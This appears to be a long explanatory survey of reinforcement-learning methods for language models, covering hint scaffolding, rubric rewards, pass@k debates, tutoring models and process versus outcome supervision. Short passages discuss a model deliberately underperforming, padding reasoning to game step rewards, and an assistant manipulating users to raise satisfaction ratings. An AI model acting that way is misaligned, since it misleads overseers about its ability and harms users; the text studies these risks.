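Scaf-GRPO stops giving hints for a problem once the model solves it unaided. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuscaRL, which withdraws support from all tasks on a fixed schedule. RuscaRL is designed for tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice.

RuscaRL uses *rubrics*, checklists whose items each add or subtract points. In one rubric, for a request to introduce reinforcement learning, an answer earns 3 points for a logical step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and loses 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. Another language model judges whether each item is met. The training reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible score, so an answer that earns only the 6 points gets 6/9, or 0.67.

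The same rubric also serves as support. During training, the prompt includes some of the checklist items, and the share of items shown to attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(t - t_0)}} \times \frac{G - i}{G - 1}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The second factor varies the support within a group. With eight attempts and a seven-item rubric, the first attempt initially sees all seven items, the second sees six, and the eighth sees none. This makes the attempts more varied, which gives GRPO more to compare.

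The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that removes the support over time. The researchers set the steepness $\alpha$ to 125 and the midpoint $t_0$ to 0.2, which makes the fade abrupt. The factor is 0.92 when 18% of training is complete, 0.5 at 20%, and 0.08 at 22%. By then, the model gets one of the seven items on its first attempt and none on the others. It spends more than three quarters of its training with almost no support.

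RuscaRL leaves out the rubric when it calculates the probabilities for the update, so it directly trains the model to give, from the request alone, the kind of answer the model wrote when it could see the rubric. This approach is closer to STaR than to Scaf-GRPO.

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 health tasks graded by rubric. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 23.4%:

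| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric as reward, no support | 52.0 |
| Full rubric in every prompt, never withdrawn | 36.8 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 |

Most of the improvement came from using the rubric as a reward, and fading support added 4.4 points. Permanent support was much worse than none, which is good evidence that withdrawal matters. The sigmoid schedule also beat a linear fade and several curved ones. The researchers think slower schedules let the model come to depend on the rubric. However, they chose the sigmoid's settings by comparing scores on HealthBench, so its advantage over other schedules may partly come from tuning.

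The benefit shrank when the model had first trained on demonstrations by GPT-4.1. RuscaRL then scored 56.9%, compared with 55.5% for the rubric reward alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, a version without instruction training, RuscaRL after demonstrations scored 35.4%, slightly below the 36.5% for the reward alone. The researchers suggest that demonstrations and support have overlapping effects, since both help the model find good answers early on.

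### A teacher model that writes the support

Both methods depend on decisions that people make before training starts, such as the order of the hints or the shape of the curve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, a different team from the one behind Scaf-GRPO, hand these decisions to a teacher model, GPT-5.5. The teacher's parameters do not change. Every ten training steps it does the following:

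1. It looks through the student's recent work, including success rates, individual attempts and whole groups of attempts, and can reread its own last three decisions.
2. It diagnoses why the student fails and proposes changes to the support.
3. The student tries tasks set aside for this purpose with the proposed strategy, with the current one and with none.
4. The teacher uses the results to adopt, combine or remove strategies.

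There are two kinds of support. A *class-level strategy* gives general advice for a type of task, and at most half of the groups in that class see it. An *instance-level hint* helps with one problem. For $x^4 - 3x^2 + 1 = 0$, the hint might be to substitute $t = x^2$, which leaves the student to solve the quadratic and recover $x$. The experiments used instance-level hints only in mathematics, where each hint was the opening part of a reference solution.

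The paper describes the teacher's decisions in ALFWorld, a text game in which the student does household tasks by typing commands. In one run, the student was failing to heat objects. The teacher read four failed attempts and found 38 actions involving the coffee machine or the stove, and none involving the microwave, the only appliance in the game that heats things. It proposed replacing the existing advice with a strategy specifically for heating.

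Support rose and fell during training and stopped completely only at testing. In one ALFWorld run, it faded almost to nothing, then increased again for tasks that needed two objects. In mathematics, the average share of the solution shown to the student rose from 28.7% to 33.7%, then fell to 26.7% at the end of training.

The checks on the teacher's proposals were essential, because bad advice can leave a student worse off than no advice. The full method reached 93.9% success on ALFWorld, compared with 86.7% for the same type of training without support. Success was only 79.8% when the teacher's strategies went into training without the checks in step 3, and 78.6% with a fixed set of strategies from an earlier project.

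### Hints that are too strong

A hint that reveals the whole solution makes every attempt succeed, so the problem again teaches nothing. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case in *AutoScaffold* using the probability that a group contains both successes and failures. For $G$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, it is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight attempts, $u$ is 0.08 when $p$ is 1%, 0.34 when $p$ is 5%, and 0.99 when $p$ is 50%. It then falls symmetrically to 0.34 at 95% and 0.08 at 99%. A hint that raises the pass rate from 1% to 99% therefore doesn't help, because the group is still just as unlikely to contain both passes and failures.

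A strategy for a whole class of tasks can overshoot in the same way. Suppose it raises the pass rate of every task in the class by the same amount, taking the average from $s$ to $\sigma$. The average variance of the rewards within a group then changes by

$$\frac{G-1}{G}(\sigma - s)(1 - \sigma - s)$$

This is positive only if $\sigma$ lies between $s$ and $1 - s$. If the student's unaided pass rate is 20%, a strategy that raises it to 50% increases the variance, one that raises it to 80% leaves the variance unchanged, and one that raises it to 90% reduces the variance. If the student already succeeds half the time, any further help reduces the variance. The teacher therefore has instructions to start withdrawing a strategy once unaided success passes 50%.

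These formulas describe how much the student can learn while the support is present but, as the paper acknowledges, not what it can do once the support is removed. Taken alone, they would favour showing a useful strategy every time. A student that always has help gets no practice at working without it, and when the researchers always showed a useful strategy on ALFWorld, success in tests without support fell to 86.0%, slightly below the rate for training with no support.

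### Whether the skill remains

AutoScaffold's students generally did better than students trained without support, even though they had no help during the tests. Besides the gain on ALFWorld, average accuracy rose from 42.1% to 46.1% on questions that require a search and from 68.7% to 70.1% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In tests of writing fast code for graphics processors, the share of correct programs rose by 4 points on the two easier levels and by 1 point on the hardest. Most of the comparison figures come from earlier papers, so small differences may be due to details of the set-up.

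Support may help less when the model is already strong. In the same mathematics comparison, Scaf-GRPO scored 68.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, no better than plain GRPO at 68.7%. The gains its developers reported were for weaker models. SAGE, in which the student writes its own hints, scored 70.0%, practically the same as AutoScaffold, so a stronger teacher isn't always necessary.

Tracking individual problems gives more direct evidence. In the first 300 steps of Scaf-GRPO training, Zhang and colleagues counted 2,670 cases in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from solving a problem only with a hint to solving it without one. With ordinary GRPO, 1,123 problems went from complete failure to success. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the counts were much closer, at 483 with Scaf-GRPO and 434 with GRPO, although this model had the largest single-answer gain on the benchmarks. The counts show that models can go on to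 solve problems without the hints they once needed, but not how many of those problems they would have learned to solve anyway.

The skills also carry over to some unfamiliar problems. After Scaf-GRPO training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, compared with 32.3% after ordinary GRPO. That is a difference of ten correct answers, but for Qwen2.5-7B the difference was only five. AutoScaffold provides broader evidence. Its student trained on two collections of search questions and improved by about as much on five other collections (4.1 points) as on those two (3.8 points). RuscaRL's gains carried over less well to two multiple-choice medical exams, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.2 and 0.2 points higher with fading support than with the rubric reward alone.

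### What support costs

Good hints take work to prepare. Scaf-GRPO requires a reference solution for every training problem and a capable model to break it into tiers. Hint quality may affect the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% with hints from DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% with hints from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. AutoScaffold automates the writing for a few dollars per run in teacher-model fees, but testing the proposed strategies with the student models also takes time.

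Scaf-GRPO also needs answers that a program can check, because its search depends on detecting when a hint has worked. Its developers say it is less suited to subjective tasks such as creative writing. Rubrics extend the approach to such tasks, but someone has to write them and a grading model has to apply them correctly. Zhou and colleagues call for more open rubric collections covering a wider range of subjects.

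## Judging what the learner can already do

Support has to fit what the learner can't yet do alone, so a teacher or trainer must first estimate what that is. The only evidence is what the learner does, which can make them seem less or more able than they are. A pupil who knows how to carry may still write 76 for 29 + 57 when tired, and a pupil who doesn't may copy 86 from a neighbour. *Competence* is what a learner is able to do, and *performance* is what the learner does on a given occasion.

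The *zone of proximal development*, a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. If a pupil gets 29 + 57 right only after a reminder to carry, the sum lies in the zone. A sum the pupil can already do alone, such as 21 + 57, lies below it, and long division may lie above it. Finding the zone requires testing the learner both with and without help. The result also depends on the help given, since a pupil who can see the full solution can answer almost any problem by copying it.

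The definition also applies to models. If a model never solves a problem alone but solves it half the time after reading the first few steps of a solution, the problem is in the model's zone for that kind of help.

### Why trainers aim for a pass rate near one half

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p$. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

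$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and each attempt is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. The variance is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.16 at a pass rate of 20% or 80%, and to about 0.02 at 2%. The less the rewards vary, the less the model can learn from the problem through GRPO.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, turned this into a limit on how much one update can improve the training objective:

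$$\text{improvement} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. The proof approximates the gain from a small parameter change using the slope of the pass rate, and the penalty using the square of the change. The best step then improves the objective by $\frac{1}{2\beta}\nabla p^\top F^{-1}\nabla p$, where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly each parameter change alters the model's outputs. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard statistical result, limits $\nabla p^\top F^{-1}\nabla p$ to at most the variance of the reward.

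The formula gives an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that problems with a 50% pass rate teach the most. Any pass rate from 30% to 70% also keeps the bound at 84% or more of its maximum, which suggests that trainers mainly need to avoid the extremes. The analysis uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### SEELE: a hint length for each problem

SEELE, the method that Li, Sun and colleagues built on this analysis, gives the model the opening of a reference solution and adjusts its length so that about half the attempts succeed. The adjustment relies on *item response theory*, which test designers use to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. If $h$ is the share of the solution shown, SEELE assumes that the pass rate is

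$$f(h) = b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(h+\mu)}}$$

where $b$ is the chance of guessing right, $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and $\mu$ reflects the model's ability relative to the problem. For example, with $b = 0$, $k = 10$ and $\mu = -0.6$, the pass rate is 0.2% without a hint, 12% with 40% of the solution, 50% with 60% of it and 88% with 80% of it. SEELE doesn't know these three numbers in advance, so it estimates them during training:

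1. The first time a problem comes up, the model sees nearly the whole solution and makes eight attempts to finish it.
2. SEELE fits the curve to the results so far and calculates the hint length that should give a 50% pass rate.
3. The model makes eight more attempts with the new hint, and the process repeats until there have been four rounds.
4. GRPO trains on all 32 attempts, with a small extra term that trains the model to imitate the hint itself. The next time the problem comes up, SEELE starts from the last estimate.

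By the third and fourth rounds, the measured pass rate was very close to 50%. As a model improves, it needs shorter hints to stay near that rate, so the support decreases without a preset schedule.

The method's headline gain of 10.0 points over GRPO comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose average on six mathematics tests taken without hints rose from 24.2% to 34.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 3.3 points, from 55.7% to 59.0%. When Li, Sun and colleagues trained the small model with hints of random length, it scored 32.1%. Most of its ten-point gain therefore came from having any hints at all on training problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed, and only part came from precise control of difficulty.

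### A model that sets its own problems

The Scaffolder in *STRETCH the Boundaries* writes new problems instead of giving help, and it is also trained toward a pass rate of one half. It writes eight problems, and a frozen copy of the same model attempts each one eight times. If a share $\hat p$ of these attempts succeed, the Scaffolder's reward is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ raised to a fixed power, which is highest when half succeed. The model then switches roles and trains on solving the new problems.

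The paper compares three targets on problems where the model must write code to make the best use of limited resources. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 63.6% of the test problems after training with a target of 0.5, 56.7% with 0.8, and 50.5% with 0.2. Training with a target of 0.5 also led to the most agreements in a bargaining task. These are single scores for one model, so they are modest evidence for choosing exactly 0.5.

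The two off-centre targets have the same variance, 0.16, so a rule based on variance alone would rate them equally, but the easier problems led to a better result. According to the paper, this is because hard problems produce fewer successful attempts to learn from.

### A problem solved once in fifty attempts

All these methods estimate the pass rate from a handful of attempts. Eight failures out of eight look like inability, but a model with a pass rate of 31% would still fail all eight about 5% of the time. Researchers who want to find rare successes use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right:

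$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Pass rate on one attempt | Chance of failing all 8 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
| 2% | 85% | 99% |
| 12.5% | 34% | almost 100% |

Whether the model can solve the problem in the middle row depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks once and needs the right answer should assume it can't. A programmer who can run tests on 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes can rely on it. A trainer can use the problem for reinforcement learning, but needs patience or larger groups, since the model learns nothing from 85% of groups of eight attempts.

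A high pass@$k$ is evidence of competence only if $k$ is realistic and the successes aren't guesses, because even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. Treating the pass rate as "performance" and pass@256 as "competence" is therefore too simple.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

One dispute about reasoning models centres on the gap between one attempt and many. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the *base models* they started from. They reasoned that if the training had added new ability, the trained models should still do better when both get hundreds of attempts.

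The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, so its average pass rate is 2% and its average pass@256 is 99%. Training raises the pass rate on the first problem to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average pass rate is now 30%, but average pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

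Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model's existing abilities more reliable but narrowed their range. On AIME24, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both received. This suggests that a stronger teacher can teach a student something it doesn't learn from its own attempts.

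#### Were the base models guessing?

A model that attempts a math problem hundreds of times can get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where luck is much less likely to produce a correct answer because a program must pass a set of tests.

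Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still think guessing distorts the comparison. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same model, counting only answers, and found that the base model overtook it given enough attempts.

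Checking so many solutions by hand is impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge them and checked some of its verdicts themselves. If the base model produces more lucky answers, mistaken approvals would mostly help that model, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. Mistaken rejections could explain that lead, because base models often write untidy solutions that the judge may misread.

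Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly and 90% of these are right, while 20% of the rest are right by luck. The average reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The result is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because training can only strengthen sound reasoning that the model already produces in some attempts.

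#### Training on problems the model can already solve

In a reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. They start from the slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's pass rate $p$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k = 256$, the slope is about 198 for a pass rate of 0.1%, 1.5 for 2%, and practically zero for 12.5%. Once a problem has produced one success in eight attempts, more training on it can therefore hardly raise pass@256. That training can still make the model's solutions more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

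(They treat any problem with a success in eight as essentially solved for pass@256. This is slightly too strong. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of producing such a success, and its pass@256 is only 72%.)

Their experiments show that training for too long can hurt a model's performance. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but its pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

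Chen and colleagues also report that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although more problems were lost than gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a problem with a pass rate of 0.3% fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails, but Chen and colleagues give failures a reward of −1 instead of 0, which can push the model away from failed approaches.

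#### New combinations of old skills

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of smaller tasks that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model would solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even pass@256 would be close to zero. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would solve the whole problem 36% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but a realistic number of attempts would have been unlikely to produce a complete solution.

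Something similar may happen in agents that use tools. According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning increased their lead over the base model as they were given more attempts at tasks that combine several steps, whereas in mathematics the lead shrinks. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agents could solve. The paper nevertheless attributes the improvement from reinforcement learning to a shift towards strategies the base model already had, mostly in how the agent uses the information it finds.

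#### Where the dispute stands

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) said in February that it was unresolved whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and later papers still disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that it doesn't, citing a Qwen3-14B model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, those pass@64 scores would mean 20 and 19 problems solved, so the drop may amount to one problem.

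*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose abilities the base model already has, because it trains on the model's own attempts. On this view, distillation and search can add new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees about ordinary reinforcement learning, but argues that a well-designed curriculum can help the model learn to solve problems it always failed before.

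Much of the disagreement is about how to describe a rise in single-attempt success from 2% to 60%. If the model could already find the answer within 256 attempts, the rise adds no new ability, but it matters a great deal to anyone who asks only once. The evidence supports the narrower claim that plain reinforcement learning often reduces the variety of a model's solutions, and with it the number of problems the model solves when given many attempts. Given the results of Chen and colleagues and those on agents, the evidence doesn't support the claim that the base model's ability sets a fixed limit. Yue and colleagues tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

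### Other ways to misjudge a model

The format of a prompt can hide what a model is able to do. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison with trained models fair, and the base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical replies. A model that solves a problem but states the answer in the wrong format may get no credit. Some of the early improvement during reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

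Leaked test items can make a model look more capable than it is. If a problem and its answer were in the model's training data, the model may answer correctly only because it memorised the answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected, or by changing the numbers in old problems.

Estimates also go out of date because the learner keeps changing. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0% of the training weight at first and 64.3% by the end. Problems chosen for suitable difficulty at the start would mostly be too easy by then. SEELE avoids this by re-estimating the hint length each time a problem comes up.

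A model may also deliberately do worse than it can, for example if its training rewarded low scores in some situations, so a low pass rate alone doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

### Estimating what a person knows

A human pupil can't attempt the same sum 256 times without learning or getting bored, so a tutor has to work from a few answers. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a standard method in tutoring software, assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and after each answer it updates the probability that the pupil knows it. Because performance can differ from competence, the method allows for *slips*, which are wrong answers from pupils who know the skill, and *guesses*, which are right answers from pupils who don't.

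Suppose the tutor initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a pupil knows how to carry, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. The pupil then gets 29 + 57 right. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through knowledge and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through guessing, so

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.12} = 0.75$$

A second right answer would raise the estimate to 0.93. A wrong first answer would have lowered it from 0.4 to 0.08. The full method also allows for learning. If each exercise has a 10% chance of teaching the skill to a pupil who lacks it, the estimate of 0.75 becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

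The calculation depends on the tutor not giving the answer away. If the tutor has just said "86", a pupil who can't carry is about as likely to write it as one who can. The guess probability rises to 0.9, so a right answer leaves the estimate at 0.4.

### Training a model to tutor

A language model trained to answer questions has a strong habit of giving the answer away. Developers have tried to train it out of tutoring models with rewards and preferences. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, used reinforcement learning to train a tutor based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student was another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose parameters stayed fixed. Each of the tutor's messages earned a reward with two parts:

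- The *progress reward* is higher when the student model gives a higher probability to a correct next reply and when its actual reply is close in meaning to a correct one.
- The *scaffold reward* depends on how much help the tutor gives. There are five levels, from open questions, through strategic, conceptual and step-by-step hints, to a full solution of a similar problem.

The scaffold reward is meant to locate the zone of proximal development. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a hint at each level of help, and the method finds the level at which the student model is most likely to reply correctly. The target is one level of help below that. A message at the target level earns between 0.5 and 1, and any other message gets a penalty that grows with its distance from the target.

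A weakness of this definition is that the method adapts to the student only when a lower level of help sometimes works better. If more help always makes a correct reply more likely, the best level is always the full example and the target is always a step-by-step hint.

The tests used 500 mathematics problems and a different simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much tutoring improved the student's success rate, how often the tutor revealed the solution, and how another model rated the teaching.

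| Tutor | Gain in problems solved (points) | Solution revealed (%) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no tutor training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference training | 16.4 | 35.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, earlier reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| UCO | 30.2 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 | −1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

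Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the untrained model, but UCO's advantage over the earlier method is small. The rate of revealed solutions fell by 2.2 percentage points, or 14.6% of the earlier rate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a reduction of 14.6 percentage points. With 500 problems, a 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The figures for every tutor except UCO also come from an earlier paper.

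Removing the scaffold reward hurt the tutor's results more than removing the progress reward. Without the scaffold reward, the gain fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points and the tutor revealed 20.2% of solutions. Without the progress reward, the gain was 28.6 points and the tutor revealed 15.6% of solutions.

LearnLM, Google's family of models for teaching, almost never revealed a solution and had the best teaching score, but its simulated student improved very little. DeepSeek-V3 produced the largest improvement but revealed nearly half the solutions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between good teaching and student improvement. This may be partly due to how improvement was measured, because a simulated student can solve more problems by repeating an answer the tutor revealed.

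Preference training can also use a simulated student. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated several possible tutor messages and trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Each score combined a rating of the teaching with another model's prediction of whether the student's next answer would be correct.

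Both methods use a language model in place of a human pupil during training. The simulated pupil doesn't get bored, and its mistakes may differ from a child's. Wei, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested UCO in a real classroom.

### What happens with real people

*From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* prompted a model to use the six methods of cognitive apprenticeship. Its researchers first analysed conversations in which 12 people who make data visualisations got advice from both a human expert and ChatGPT. The experts gave support such as hints 32 times and asked people to explain their reasoning 15 times. ChatGPT never did either, but it demonstrated a solution 73 times, compared with 23 for the experts.

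In the main study, 24 practitioners each discussed one of their own visualisations with both the mentoring version and an ordinary one, in random order. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* reports that the mentoring version was better at making people reflect on their choices, but took more effort. People still exploring or developing a design strongly preferred it, while some who were evaluating a nearly finished one wanted the ordinary version's direct answers. The study relied on surveys, interviews and records of the conversations, which show how people experienced the advice but not whether they became better designers.

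Students who use ordinary chatbots may never get beyond the demonstration. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 14 university students write three programs while thinking aloud: one to find the largest of several numbers, a countdown timer and a game. The students could use any resource, and eleven asked a language model for a complete solution at least once, often before writing any code for the two harder tasks. One student asked the model to teach the method without giving the answer and got a complete program anyway.

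Many students did try to understand what they received. Eight spent an average of 3.9 minutes reading generated code, but the seven who adapted it spent an average of only 0.8 minutes adapting it. Hak and colleagues call this *pseudo-apprenticeship*, because the students studied expert solutions but rarely went on to practise with less and less help.

The study included only students who already used language models for their assignments, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It also lasted only an hour and didn't test what the students could do alone afterwards. Their finished programs can't show this either, because a student who copies working code hands in the same program as one who could have written it.

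## Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution, because it uses *outcome supervision*, which is feedback that depends only on the final answer. The alternative is *process supervision*, which is feedback on the individual steps that lead to the answer.

Suppose a model answers a question $x$ in steps $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ and ends with the answer $a$. If the correct answer is $a^*$, the outcome reward is

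$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Process supervision gives each step its own score, based on the question and everything written up to that point:

$$r_h = r(x, y_1, \ldots, y_h)$$

Trainers can apply each score to its own step or combine the scores into one number for the whole attempt. For the combined number, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) uses the share of steps that are correct, while *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is correct.

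The way step scores are combined affects what a model could gain by padding its reasoning. Suppose an attempt has nine correct steps and one wrong step, scored 1 or 0. The share of correct steps is 0.9, and the product of the scores is 0. Ten more correct but pointless steps would raise the share to 0.95 and leave the product at 0. When the scores are probabilities, extra steps lower the product. If each step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for twenty.

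### Correct steps and useful steps

A high score can mean that a step is correct, or that it makes a right final answer more likely. Usefulness in this sense depends on the model that has to finish the solution. If $q_h$ is the probability that the model will reach the right answer after writing step $h$, the step's *progress* is

$$q_h - q_{h-1}$$

Correctness and progress scores differ when two errors cancel. Suppose a model adding 29 + 57 gets the 6 right and carries the 1, but then writes 2 + 5 = 8 and forgets to add the carry. Its answer, 86, is right, but both mistakes get low correctness scores. Now suppose the chance of a right answer was 90% before the wrong sum and 10% after it, since adding the carry would now give 96. The wrong sum gets a progress score of −0.8. Forgetting the carry raises the chance to 100% and gets a score of +0.9, so training on progress would encourage that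 mistake.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of a model reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12.

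Conversely, a step can be true but make no progress on the sum, such as "29 is a prime number". Labellers for Lightman and colleagues could mark such steps "neutral". Early on, labellers built solutions by choosing among possible next steps, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress.

Lightman and colleagues picked out right answers about equally often whether they counted neutral steps as correct (78.2%) or incorrect (77.4%). But they were choosing among finished solutions from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, how neutral steps are counted could matter much more, because the model could learn to pad its solutions with them.

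Progress scores also have a simple relation to the outcome reward. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} (q_h - q_{h-1}) = q_H - q_0$$

The final value, $q_H$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while $q_0$ is the same for every attempt at the question. Progress rewards therefore spread the outcome reward over the steps without changing which attempts earn the most. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a more general version of this, and also proves that rewarding $q_h$ itself, instead of the change in it, can lead to a worse model. For example, a model could collect extra reward by adding steps while its chances of a right answer are high.

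In mathematics, a scorer trained on final answers can still learn to judge whether each step is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally.

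They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A wrong step in arithmetic rarely helps, but an assistant that manipulates people may get better satisfaction ratings. It may also be unclear what a correct step is for an AI agent. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of an agent's individual action has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

### The argument for rewarding steps

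Process supervision shows where the error is. If a ten-step solution fails at step eight, a step label lets the trainer penalise that step without penalising the seven before it, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward penalises all ten.

The difference grows on long problems. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Only 0.5% of its attempts will be free of errors. If any error makes the final answer wrong, then in 96% of groups, all eight attempts will fail and the model will learn nothing from them under GRPO. Labels on the steps still show how far each attempt got before its first mistake, which is about nine steps on average. Lightman and colleagues similarly point out that when most solutions to hard problems contain an error, labeling one more solution "wrong" adds little information for training a scorer.

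The argument for process supervision most relevant to safety is that it rewards a model's methods instead of its results. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that deals with the same user many times. If its reward is the user's total satisfaction, it can gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant might still influence the user, but an action earns no extra reward for the changes it later causes in the user's preferences.

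This last argument holds only if the scores measure correctness, or at least human approval. Progress scores can locate a fatal mistake, but they reward any method that gets the result, including manipulation. People must also understand the task well enough to judge the steps. In chip design, an example from Uesato and colleagues, a program can measure a layout's area and power use, but only an expert can judge the individual design choices. Even then, a judge sees only the written steps, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

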